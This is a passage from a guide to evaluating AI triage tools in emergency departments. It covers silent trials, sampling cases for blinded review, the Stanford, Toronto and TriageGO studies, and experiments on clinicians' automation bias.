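For every visit, the log should hold the inputs as the tool received them, the tool's output, the triage level the nurse assigned, the time of each, and any error. An average delay can hide much longer ones. In the Toronto system, half of the messages took less than 4.61 seconds to pass through, but one in ten took more than 64 seconds, which is a long time in a triage assessment of three to five minutes. The results must also include visits with no output. If the feed fails at random for 5% of visits and the tool catches 90% of urgent patients in the rest, it catches only 85.5% of urgent patients overall.

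Researchers can compare a tool directly with nurses if the nurses log their own judgements. At six Mount Sinai emergency departments, triage nurses recorded whether they expected the hospital to admit each patient, and researchers compared these predictions with a model's across 46,912 visits. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) gives a sensitivity of 64.8% for the nurses and 70.8% for the model. Accuracy was 81.6% for the nurses and 85.4% for the model, but the nurses' figures imply that the hospitals admitted about 20% of patients, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been about 80% accurate.

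### Stanford's pilot for early ECGs

Patients who may be having a heart attack should get an electrocardiogram (ECG) within ten minutes of arrival. Stanford's emergency department built a model to pick them out, and Bunney, Miller and colleagues, in *In Vitro to In Vivo Translation of AI for Clinical Use*, describe its silent pilot. The team programmed the model into the medical record system, ran it silently for a short period, compared its decisions with those of the original model on the same patients, corrected the faults and ran it again. They found five faults:

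| What the team checked | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Choice of patients | The tool scored children and other patients who weren't eligible |
| Risk calculation | The threshold lacked its fourth decimal place |
| Threshold rule | Someone had typed ">" instead of "≥" |
| Data for monitoring | The report listed only the patients whom the tool had selected |
| Final decision | In 21 encounters, the decision didn't match the calculated risk |

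None of these faults would have shown up in a test on old records, because they arose when staff moved the model into the hospital's software. The incomplete report may have been the most serious, since nobody could have used it to find the patients the tool missed.

The installed version and the original model made the same decision in 96% of cases, with a kappa of 0.88. The disagreements came from missing data and differences in calculation. These figures measure how faithfully Stanford installed the model, so a bad model could score just as well. The pilot didn't measure whether patients got their ECGs sooner.

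Some silent trials find no such problems. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (2020) describes a model that read emergency patients' chest X-rays. A preliminary version ran silently from 22 May 2020. It returned a prediction in about two seconds, and its results were comparable to its earlier AUC of 0.748.

### How long to run the trial

Tonekaboni and colleagues planned a six-month trial so that they could see rare events and any change over time. With about 200 new patients a month, they expected to assess up to 1,200 children.

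An emergency department collects cases much faster. If it sees 150 patients a day and 3% are critically ill, it will see 300 critically ill patients in 67 days. If the tool misses none of them, its true miss rate is unlikely to be as high as 1%. But a trial also has to run long enough for technical failures to occur. The live feed for the Michigan infection model failed on 10 of 356 days. If such failures occurred at random, a two-week trial would have about a two-in-three chance of including none. The trial should also cover nights, weekends and, if possible, a software update and a change of junior staff.

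### Choosing which cases to review

Reviewers can't read ten thousand triage notes, so the evaluator has to choose a sample. With a simple random sample, reviewers would spend most of their time on cases where the tool and the nurse agreed. Those cases can't show which of the two is better, because both were right or both were wrong. The evaluator should therefore review a larger share of the disagreements, then weight the results as in a test on records.

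Suppose the tool and the nurses each mark the same 10,000 patients as urgent or not urgent, and they disagree about 1,000. The reviewers have time for 600 cases. They read a random 400 of the disagreements, so each counts as 2.5 cases, and a random 200 of the 9,000 agreements, so each counts as 45.

| | Visits | Reviewed | Tool wrong in sample | Estimated tool errors | Estimated nurse errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
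| Tool and nurse disagree | 1,000 | 400 | 160 | 400 | 600 |
| Tool and nurse agree | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 164 | 580 | 780 |

Without weighting, the tool would seem to be wrong in 164 of 600 cases, or 27%. The weighted estimate of its error rate is 5.8%, compared with 7.8% for the nurses. A simple random sample of 600 would have included only about 60 disagreements, too few to distinguish the two error rates with any confidence.

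The estimate of 180 shared errors is the weak point because it rests on four cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to 450. These errors matter for safety because neither the tool nor the nurse would catch them. The evaluator should therefore review more of the patients whom both marked as not urgent and fewer of those whom both marked as urgent.

The reviewers should receive the cases in mixed order, without the tool's level, the nurse's level or any sign of which group a case came from. In the Toronto protocol, the reviewers are trainees who work in the unit but aren't responsible for patients while they take part. A trainee goes to the bedside, scans a code that identifies the patient and records a risk estimate. A tablet shows the model's estimate only after that, and the trainee can correct it and comment on it. The plan is to score the model against the corrected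 estimate. The trainee's original estimate would be a better standard, because the model's figure couldn't have influenced it.

### Going on, repairing or stopping

The hospital should write its criteria before the trial starts. For a tool that recommends ESI levels, it might decide to proceed if the tool returns a level before the nurse decides in at least 98% of visits and misses no larger a share of level 1 and 2 patients than the nurses do. If the tool fails either test and engineers find the cause, they fix it and repeat the trial. If they find no cause, or the tool fails again, the hospital stops. The criteria should also state whether the whole confidence interval must meet the limit or only the estimate, since a small trial can easily pass on the estimate alone.

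Kwong, Erdman and colleagues built the infant kidney model that Joshi and colleagues use as an example, and *The silent trial* (2022) describes the best-documented repair. The study is four years old and is not about triage, but it reports each attempted fix separately. The model predicts from an ultrasound image whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage that will need surgery. Without the model, doctors scan these children every few months for years, and some have tests that involve needles, catheters and radiation.

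The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, which consisted of 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. The silent trial ran from August to December 2020 at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. A separate research team recorded the model's predictions for 523 scans from 150 children, and the clinical team didn't see the predictions. In the trial, the model's AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney as blocked.

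Kwong and colleagues suspected three changes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. The share of blocked kidneys that were on the right had risen from 36% to 42%. The image format had also changed from JPEG to PNG.

| Test data | Version of the model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | Original | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
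| First silent trial | Original | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Images saved as JPEG | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| First silent trial | Images saved as JPEG, age and side added | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | Images saved as JPEG, retrained | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The file format accounts for nearly all of the failure, although the paper's abstract names all three changes as problems. Adding age and side raised the AUC by only 0.01, while saving the new images as JPEGs raised it by 0.34. The specificity of 0% had already suggested a technical fault, since a modest change in the patients' ages is unlikely to make a model flag everyone. A triage tool could fail in the same way if it had learned from temperatures in Celsius and the emergency department's live feed sent them in Fahrenheit.

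The result of 0.84 doesn't prove that the repair worked, because the team had found the repair by experimenting on those same scans. They therefore retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans from 202 children. The model's AUC in that trial was 0.92, which is stronger evidence that the repair worked.

Even so, the recovery was less complete than the AUC suggests. Specificity was 52%, well below the original 69%, and only about one in five flags was correct. The 99% sensitivity is also less certain than it looks, because the 75 scans of blocked kidneys came from just 28 children, and the 100% sensitivity for girls is based on six scans.

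The team also asked families during the trial what they thought about AI. Of the 44 who answered, 68% supported its use in their care. Some of the others feared that it would replace their contact with the doctor. The team used the answers to decide what to explain to families.

### What published silent trials measure

In early 2026, *Nature Health* published the first review of silent trials in medicine, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues. Its preprint, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, covers work from 2015 to 2025. The reviewers found 891 articles and included 75.

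Most of the 75 studies reported AUC, predictive values and similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the tool's outputs against the judgment of clinicians on the spot, and how thoroughly they did so varied widely. The reviewers also found less discussion of how staff would work with the tool, or of what patients and staff thought of it. Tikhomirov adds, in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. A buyer who hears that a tool "passed a silent trial" therefore knows very little until the supplier explains what the trial measured.

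There are no formal guidelines for these trials. As of February 2026, an international group called CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials) was still developing guidance that would also cover local fairness checks, data security, the tool's fit with daily work and patient involvement. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review from 2026, also found that methods vary and are not standardised. Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI and wants silent trials to become mandatory, also co-wrote the *Nature Health* review, the kidney study and the Toronto intensive care protocol. Much of the published case for silent trials therefore comes from one circle of researchers, though the Stanford pilot supports it independently.

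### When a hidden output points to danger

Suppose the tool assigns level 1 to a man whom the nurse has put in level 4, and an analyst checking the log notices this while he is still in the waiting room. If the analyst tells the nurse, the trial is no longer silent for that patient, but if the analyst says nothing and the man collapses, the hospital will have ignored a warning.

The closest developed debate is about research scans that reveal a problem nobody was looking for. *A Just Standard* describes a proposal by Susan Wolf and colleagues that sorts such findings by their likely benefit to the participant. The proposal says researchers should disclose life-threatening conditions such as brain tumours, may disclose serious but untreatable ones, and should not offer findings that are unlikely to matter. Under that scheme, the analyst should speak up if the warning is real.

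But a tool on trial can raise false alarms, and when critical illness is rare, most of its flags can be false. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* makes a similar objection to the idea that researchers must look for dangerous findings because rescuing people is easy. False alarms burden participants and take resources to weed out, and even a correct finding may not help the patient.

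Researchers could avoid the problem by not opening the log until the next day. But *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* argues that if researchers have a duty to disclose what they happen to see, they can also have a duty to look. The paper concedes that they may have no such duty at present, because the costs are high and the benefits uncertain. The same holds for an untested triage tool, so it is reasonable to keep the log closed during the shift, though this reason weakens as evidence of the tool's accuracy builds up.

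If someone watches the output live, the protocol should include a narrow rule for when to alert staff. A senior clinician who neither treats the patients nor scores the trial could review the most extreme disagreements, such as when the tool assigns level 1 and the nurse assigns level 4 or 5. If the triage record supports the tool's warning, the clinician calls the nurse in charge. The team logs the call and scores the case on the levels assigned before the call. The patient's outcome is no longer a fair check of those levels, because the call may have changed it.

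Warnings can also come from the reviewers. A reviewer at the bedside who sees a child turning blue must get help, as any clinician would. If reviewers read a record the next day and conclude that the department sent home a patient with a probable heart attack, the hospital should phone the patient at once. These warnings rest on a clinician's judgement, so the doubts about the tool do not apply to them.

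The ethics board needs to approve this rule explicitly. In the Toronto intensive care protocol, the board waived patients' consent partly because the trial would not change their care, and that reason no longer fully holds once staff may act on a hidden flag. Review requirements also vary. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a silent trial in the United States would probably go through a faster form of ethics review, while the Singapore hospital classed its chatbot test as quality assessment and required no review.

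### What staff would do with the output

A silent trial measures the tool's performance on live data, but it can't show how nurses will respond to the recommendations, because they don't see them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore leaves automation bias, overrides and effects on workflow to later studies in which clinicians see the output.

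In the invented trial of 10,000 visits, nurses would make 780 errors if they ignored the tool and 580 if they always followed it. If they followed it only when it was right, they would make only the 180 errors they share with the tool. If they followed it only when it was wrong, they would make 1,180. The silent trial's results are compatible with all four totals, and the last two depend entirely on whether nurses can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

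## Measuring clinicians and the tool together

Once nurses see a tool's recommendations, the hospital has to evaluate the decisions they make with it. The easiest figure to collect is how often the nurse's final triage level matches the tool's, because the software logs both. Agreement would also be high if nurses had stopped checking the tool, so a high figure doesn't prove that clinicians trust the tool for good reason, though a supplier may present it as proof.

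### Independent and exposed agreement

Independent agreement is how often the nurse and the tool choose the same triage level when neither answer could have influenced the other. A silent trial measures this. Exposed agreement is how often they match after the nurse has seen the tool's recommendation.

If a nurse and the tool assign triage levels separately, their agreement is some evidence that the level is correct, because they won't often choose the same wrong level unless they share a blind spot. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the nurse has seen the tool's answer, because the nurse can match it by clicking "accept". Kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for copying.

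Suppose a nurse and a tool triage 1,000 patients independently and agree on 700. Of the other 300, the nurse is right about 150, the tool is right about 100, and neither is right about 50. The hospital then shows the nurse the tool's recommendations, and she switches to them for half of the 300, picked at random. Agreement rises from 70% to 85%, but 25 fewer patients get the right triage level, because she gains 50 correct answers from the tool and gives up 75 of her own.

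The result depends on which answers she changes:

| When the nurse switches | Switches | Agreement afterwards | Nurse right, out of the 300 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 70% | 150 | – |
| For a random half | 150 | 85% | 125 | −25 |
| Always | 300 | 100% | 100 | −50 |
| For 60 of the 100 where the tool is right, 30 of the 150 where she is right and 20 of the other 50 | 110 | 81% | 180 | +30 |
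| Only where the tool is right | 100 | 80% | 250 | +100 |
| Only where she is right | 150 | 85% | 0 | −150 |

The best result in the table comes with 80% agreement, and full agreement gives a worse result than having no tool. Two rows have 85% agreement but differ by 125 correct decisions.

If the nurse switches in a share *a* of the 100 disagreements where the tool is right and a share *b* of the 150 where she is right, the number of correct decisions changes by 100*a* − 150*b*. For that number to rise, she must be more than one and a half times as likely to switch when the tool is right as when she is. Even random switching would help if the tool were right in more of the disagreements than she was. A hospital can estimate the 100 and the 150 from its silent trial, but it can learn *a* and *b* only by watching nurses use the tool.

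### Why reviewers must not see the tool's answer

Expert reviewers who see the tool's answer can drift towards it just as the nurse can, and the scores then favour the tool.

Reviewers of the same 300 disagreements might find the right level every time if they worked blind, but accept the tool's answer in half of the 200 cases where it is wrong if they could see it. The tool would then score 200 out of 300 instead of 100, and the nurse would score 75 instead of 150 because the reviewers would mark half of her correct answers as errors. The tool would score far higher even though the nurse judged these patients more accurately.

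Hiding the tool's answer during scoring isn't enough if the reviewer saw it earlier. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 laypeople in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were likely to be guilty. Each person judged three cases and saw advice from a supposed AI system, which was wrong in the third case. One group gave their own judgement before they saw the advice. The other group saw the advice first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement on a separate screen that didn't show the advice.

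On the case with wrong advice, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen the advice judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. On the two cases with correct advice, 63.2% of those who had seen it got both right, compared with 35.1% of the others. Judgements moved towards the advice whether it was right or wrong, which makes anyone who has seen the tool's advice unsuitable as a reviewer. Senior nurses may resist this influence better than laypeople judging crimes, but a hospital need not rely on that if it keeps the reviewers blind to the advice.

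The tool can also influence the notes that reviewers read. A nurse who has seen "level 2, fast heart rate" on the screen may write more about the heart rate than she otherwise would. The safest text for review is what the nurse entered before the recommendation appeared.

### The TriageGO study

The largest study of triage nurses working with a live tool examined TriageGO, the risk model that Levin and colleagues describe. The main results appear in *Impact of artificial intelligence–based triage decision support on emergency department care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025, *NEJM AI*). The study covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments at Yale New Haven, a US health system, and compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. The departments started using it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023.

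The study tested whether triage had become safer mainly by looking at critical care patients, meaning those who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. Nurses placed 83.1% of these patients in level 1 or 2 after the change, up from 78.8% before it, so the share they under-triaged fell from about 21% to 17%. The study found no significant change for patients who needed emergency surgery.

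Levin and colleagues used the same visits for a later economic analysis, which includes the number of patients at each level. The shares for levels 1 and 2 below were calculated by subtraction.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Critical care patients placed in level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| All patients placed in level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| All patients placed in level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
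| All patients placed in level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The table shows that nurses caught more of the critical patients while placing a smaller share of all patients in levels 1 and 2, so they did not improve simply by giving everyone a more urgent level. The growth in visits may explain part of the smaller share if the extra patients were mostly mild cases. It can't explain the whole shift towards the less urgent levels, because nurses placed 12,366 more patients in levels 4 and 5 while total visits grew by only 7,840.

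The typical stay shortened by 19 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. Departments often send level 4 and 5 patients through a fast track, so moving patients out of level 3 could plausibly save time.

This is good evidence that triage improved, but weaker evidence that the tool's advice was the cause. The study had no comparison group of departments without the tool over the same months. Introducing a triage tool also brings training and attention from managers, either of which could make nurses more careful. The staggered start makes it less likely that one outside event, such as a wave of COVID-19, explains the result in all three departments. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences may account for some of the changes in visit numbers and length of stay.

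The outcome measure also favours TriageGO, because the study judged nurses' triage levels partly by the events that the tool predicts. A nurse who began to rank patients more like the tool would therefore tend to score better, even when an expert panel might prefer her original level.

Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the product. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of the Danaher Corporation. Danaher funded the economic analysis. Jeremiah Hinson, an author of both papers, works for another Danaher subsidiary. He, Levin and the university are entitled to royalties from the tool. Andrew Taylor, who led the *NEJM AI* study, reports research funding from a third subsidiary. These ties do not mean the counts are wrong, but a team without them should repeat the study before other hospitals rely on its results.

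### Did agreeing with TriageGO make nurses better?

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses with each other and found that those who often agreed with the tool outperformed it, while those who seldom agreed did worse. A manager might conclude that the second group should follow the tool more often.

The same pattern would appear if the tool had no influence at all. Suppose that a tool decides correctly whether a patient needs level 1 or 2 in 85% of cases, and two nurses make the same decision without ever seeing its output. One is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. If their errors are unrelated to the tool's, the better nurse will agree with it on 78% of patients:

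(0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.78

The same calculation gives 64% for the weaker nurse. The nurse who agrees with the tool more often outperforms it, while the other does worse. Neither has taken any advice, and the stronger nurse's skill produces both the higher agreement and the better results.

Copying the tool can't explain the best nurses' results, because they score higher than it does. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would score exactly the same as the tool. To score higher, she must be right more often than the tool in the cases where they differ.

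A nurse who does worse than the tool would raise her score by accepting every recommendation. Accepting only a few more might not help, because those could be the cases she judges well. She may also face harder decisions than a colleague on the day shift, for example if she mostly triages ambulance arrivals or works nights when the department is short of staff.

A hospital can use records from before the tool's introduction to check whether the tool explains why nurses who agree with it more often perform better. It runs the tool on each nurse's old visits and calculates how often the nurse and the tool agreed and how well the nurse did. If the nurses with high agreement were already better than the others, the tool didn't create that difference. To measure the tool's effect, the hospital would have to randomly show recommendations for some visits and hide them for others.

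### Combining nurses and a model at Mount Sinai

In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared nurses' predictions with a model's at Mount Sinai. Neither could influence the other, so the study tests whether two independent judgements are better than one. The researchers collected predictions from 574 nurses at 46,912 of 53,755 visits in September and October 2024. Both the nurses and the model predicted admission, not urgency.

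Reports differ on the number of hospitals in the study. The researchers' paper gives the number as six. Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, refers to "the seven-hospital Health System", which Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* turned into a "seven-hospital study". The paper is the better source, and seven appears to be the number of hospitals in the whole health system.

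The researchers counted each nurse's answer as a vote alongside the model's. The combined vote was right in 86.2% of visits and the model alone in 86.7%, so adding the nurses' votes did not improve accuracy.

The nurse's vote largely repeated judgements the model had already used. The model's inputs included the ESI level and the written triage note, both of which come from the nurse, and the ESI level was among its strongest single predictors. The result therefore does not show that nurses' judgement is worthless once a hospital has a model. To find out what nurses contribute, the researchers would need to remove the ESI level and the note from the model's inputs and measure how far its accuracy falls.

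Counting votes is also a crude way to combine two judgements, because a nurse who is certain gets the same vote as one who is guessing. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which a simple score performed better than the nurses overall, but worse when the nurses were confident. Cameron's team suggested using the score and letting nurses overrule it when they felt certain. A hospital can test this form of selective switching by asking nurses how confident they are in each answer.

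Overall accuracy can also hide a large loss. For the comparison with the combined votes, the model predicted admission only when it estimated a probability of at least 50%, and it missed 4,986 of the 9,123 patients who were admitted. With a 30% threshold, it missed 2,668, but its accuracy fell to 85.4%. A combination could therefore find many more of the admitted patients and still appear to add nothing when judged by accuracy.

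Such a study could most usefully publish a table of how many patients the nurse and the model both got right, how many only one of them got right, and how many both got wrong. At the 30% threshold, nurses were wrong on 18.4% of visits and the model on 14.6%. If the nurses made every error the model made plus some of their own, choosing between their answers could give at most 85.4% accuracy. If they never erred on the same visit, choosing the correct answer each time would give 100%. The two error rates alone don't show where the best achievable accuracy falls between these limits.

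### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. To measure it, researchers must know what people would have decided without the tool and observe what they do when the tool is wrong. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which working triage nurses used a tool with planted errors. The closest evidence comes from members of the public and nursing students.

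*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which laypeople judged how urgently someone needed care, consulted either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and then judged again.

| Share of correct answers | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
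| Non-emergencies | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Cases suitable for self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada's users improved significantly overall, but ChatGPT's did not. ChatGPT still changed people's answers. Its users recognised significantly fewer of the cases that needed no medical care and more of the emergencies, although the rise for emergencies could be due to chance. Their overall figure barely changed because the losses in cases that needed no care offset gains in the others.

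The trial also shows how users responded to the advice. Ada gave correct advice on 170 occasions when the user's first answer was wrong, and the user changed to the right answer on 63 of them (37%). It gave wrong advice on 29 occasions when the first answer was right, and the user abandoned the right answer on eight (28%). Users followed wrong advice at a fairly high rate, but Ada didn't give it often. They stayed wrong after correct advice far more often, 107 times, and an evaluation that looked only for automation bias would have missed this failure.

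Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant viewed ten patients' vital signs and laboratory results on a remote monitoring display and rated, from 0 to 10, their concern that each patient was heading for an emergency. Some cases came with no AI help, some with a predicted percentage risk, some with notes that highlighted relevant data, and some with both.

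Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. These figures are changes in a score based on concern ratings, not percentages of patients misjudged. The same display can greatly improve or worsen performance depending on whether the prediction is right.

The highlighted data made little difference, even when it contradicted the prediction. Hospitals should remember this when a supplier offers explanations as a safeguard. Hong and colleagues found that clinicians regard technical charts as a burden and prefer plain-language summaries that follow clinical guidelines. But an explanation that nurses like may not help them notice a mistake, so a test should include wrong recommendations, shown with the explanations the product would give in use.

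*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
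|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions probably raised accuracy in the first column, so the difference between the columns isn't purely harm from wrong ones. The figures don't show how the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion. A triage nurse's task also differs from classifying an image, because she can look at the patient and ask another question.

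Automation bias is only one reason a clinician using a tool can perform worse than the tool alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model scored higher when it worked alone. Perhaps the physicians asked it the wrong questions or didn't accept its answers. The model is now old, but a newer one would not by itself fix either problem.

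More recent trials study automation bias directly. *Trust or Verify* (2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial designed to measure how much 44 physicians over-rely on ChatGPT-4o in diagnosis. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a possible remedy, withholding the AI's output from clinicians in some cases. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition that is present.

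In triage, a false negative is an under-triaged patient. If a tool hides its uncertain recommendations, a nurse might take a blank screen to mean that the tool has found nothing to worry about. The supplier should therefore show what nurses do when no recommendation appears, and count the urgent patients they miss.

Clinicians under time pressure can rely too little or too much on the same tool. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for time-critical medical events, 12 participants ignored the AI's recommendations. An emergency physician in the study described changing some decisions after seeing a recommendation, without always being sure the changes were right. A surgical resident worried that clinicians "quickly start to anchor on the AI unconsciously". Participants were less concerned about a version that only gathered and summarised information, though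 some pointed out that a summary could also be incomplete or misleading.

### Record, reveal, record

The self-triage trial could separate good changes from bad ones because it recorded an answer before and after the advice. A hospital can do the same with its nurses:

1. The nurse assesses the patient or written case and enters a level. The software locks it and stores the time.
2. The software shows the tool's recommendation and any explanation.
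3. The nurse enters a final level, which may be the same.
4. Blinded reviewers later decide the correct level without seeing either of the nurse's levels or the tool's.

With live patients, one exception is essential. A nurse who recognises a level 1 patient starts treatment at once and completes the record afterwards.

A corrected error is a wrong first triage level that becomes right, and an introduced error is a right first level that becomes wrong. The evaluator should report the two counts separately because a net figure hides the patients the tool harmed. A tool that corrects 40 errors and introduces 30 has the same net benefit as one that corrects 10 and introduces none, but the first puts 30 patients at new risk. Each count should also separate under-triage from over-triage, since they cause different amounts of harm.

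These counts measure how often users changed their answers, which the silent trial could not do. In the invented trial of 10,000 visits, the nurses alone made 780 errors and disagreed with the tool on 1,000 patients. The tool was right on 600 of these and the nurses on 400. If nurses changed their answers at the same rates as Ada's users, they would correct about 222 errors and introduce about 110, leaving 668. That is fewer than the 780 they made alone, but more than the 580 they would make by always following the tool.

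The estimate is very uncertain because the rate for introduced errors rests on eight cases out of 29. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 13% to 47%, so there could be about 50 to 190 introduced errors.

Recording the triage level a clinician chooses before seeing the tool's advice is useful for measurement, but the hospital shouldn't assume that it protects patients. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged first lost most of their advantage once they saw the wrong advice. After seeing it, 43.2% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the group that saw the advice from the start. Agudo and colleagues also cite experiments by other teams in which judging first improved decisions, so it is worth testing in triage.

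Their results also show why it isn't enough to count the nurses who accept a wrong recommendation. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong advice, while 67 chose "medium", halfway between the advice and the evidence. Similarly, a nurse whose own judgement was level 2 might choose level 3 after the tool recommended level 4. She would then have under-triaged the patient because of the tool, without accepting its recommendation. The evaluator should therefore score every change of level, including changes that end between the two answers.

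### Controls for the test

A nurse who takes a second look at a case may spot her own mistake without the tool. If the test doesn't control for this, evaluators will credit the tool with the correction. Some nurses, chosen at random, should therefore enter a first triage level, see a screen prompting them to check it, and enter a final level, all without seeing the tool's recommendation.

The protocol can also change how nurses work. A nurse who knows that advice is coming may put less thought into her first answer, which would make the tool seem more helpful than it is. Another may switch less often than she would in normal use because she has already committed to an answer. If the hospital plans to show the recommendation before the nurse enters a triage level, it should test that arrangement with a third group and compare the final decisions.

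Nurses' first answers can also drift as they get used to the tool. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people judged whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, both before and after seeing an AI's advice. One version of the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases. Repeated advice could influence the answers people gave before they saw the advice for a new patient. The researchers noticed this only after registering their plan, so it needs a dedicated test. If the same thing happens in triage, nurses' first levels would agree with the tool more often over the weeks, and a hospital might mistake this for better triage.

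To detect the drift, the evaluator needs each nurse to triage one set of cases before using the tool and a similar set, without its help, after several weeks of use. If a nurse has started to repeat the tool's characteristic errors, her first answers are no longer independent of it.

### Planting known errors

A good tool makes few mistakes, so an ordinary test gives evaluators few chances to see how nurses respond to them. Evaluators can plant errors in a simulation, but they must not do so with live patients, because a planted error could delay someone's treatment.

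The best errors to plant are those the tool made in the silent trial, because nurses will meet the same kinds of mistakes in use. Showing level 3 for the woman with abdominal pain, a fast pulse and low blood pressure is more informative than showing level 5 for a patient in cardiac arrest, which is too easy to catch. The set should include patients the tool rates as less urgent than they are and patients it rates as more urgent. The first few recommendations should be correct so that nurses have a reason to trust the tool.

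The error rate used in the test also matters. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Nurses who see that many mistakes may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. But tests with realistic error rates take a long time. To observe 200 wrong recommendations at a rate of 5%, the evaluator needs 4,000 assessments, or 100 cases from each of 40 nurses. At two minutes a case, that takes each nurse more than three hours. An error rate of 10% would halve the time. The evaluator should choose a rate in advance and publish it with the results.

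Having many nurses assess some cases each is better than having a few assess very many, because nurses differ in how readily they defer to the tool. The group should include new and experienced staff, and the results should show each nurse separately, without names. An average introduced-error rate of 10% could mean that every nurse defers occasionally or that a few accept almost all of the tool's recommendations, and the hospital would deal with these two problems differently. After the test, someone should tell the nurses which recommendations were wrong, so that nobody learns a planted error and repeats it at work.

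As in the earlier stages, the evaluator should set a limit on introduced under-triage before the test begins. In many places the law requires a human to oversee the tool, but a nurse's right to overrule it protects patients only if she recognizes when to use it.

### Time and workload

A tool that improves decisions can still lengthen the queue. If considering a recommendation adds 20 seconds per patient, a department that sees 150 patients a day spends 50 more minutes of nursing time on triage. The software can record when the nurse opens the case, enters an initial triage level, sees the recommendation and enters the final level. The evaluator should report the longest delays as well as the average, and separately report the time nurses spend on cases where they disagree with the tool.

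Triage times must be compared with those of ordinary triage, because entering two levels takes longer than entering one. The control group enters two levels without ever seeing a recommendation, so its extra time is the time the second entry takes. Subtracting this from the extra time in the group that sees recommendations leaves the time that the advice itself takes.

Nurses should also rate their workload on a standard questionnaire at the end of each session. Some of the simulation should include interruptions, a full waiting room and a time limit, because a nurse who checks every recommendation in a quiet training room may not do so at the end of a night shift. If introduced errors increase under pressure, the figures from the quiet room will understate the risk in the department.

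## Testing the effect on patient care

A simulation can show how nurses decide when they see a tool's recommendations, but not what happens to patients in a real waiting room. In a live department, a better decision helps a patient only if somebody acts on it sooner, and moving one patient forward moves others back. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat an AI tool as an intervention on patients, to be judged by its effect on their outcomes and safety. Measuring that effect requires comparing care with and without the tool, and the result depends heavily on how the hospital sets up the comparison.

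### Starting with a small supervised pilot

Even after a successful silent trial, the first live test should be small. A few trained nurses use the tool on real patients for some weeks and make the final decisions, while someone on site has the authority to switch it off. The pilot might begin on weekday shifts and move to nights only after the first problems are fixed. Each day, a senior nurse should review every patient whose triage level became less urgent after a nurse saw the recommendation, because those are the patients the tool may have harmed.

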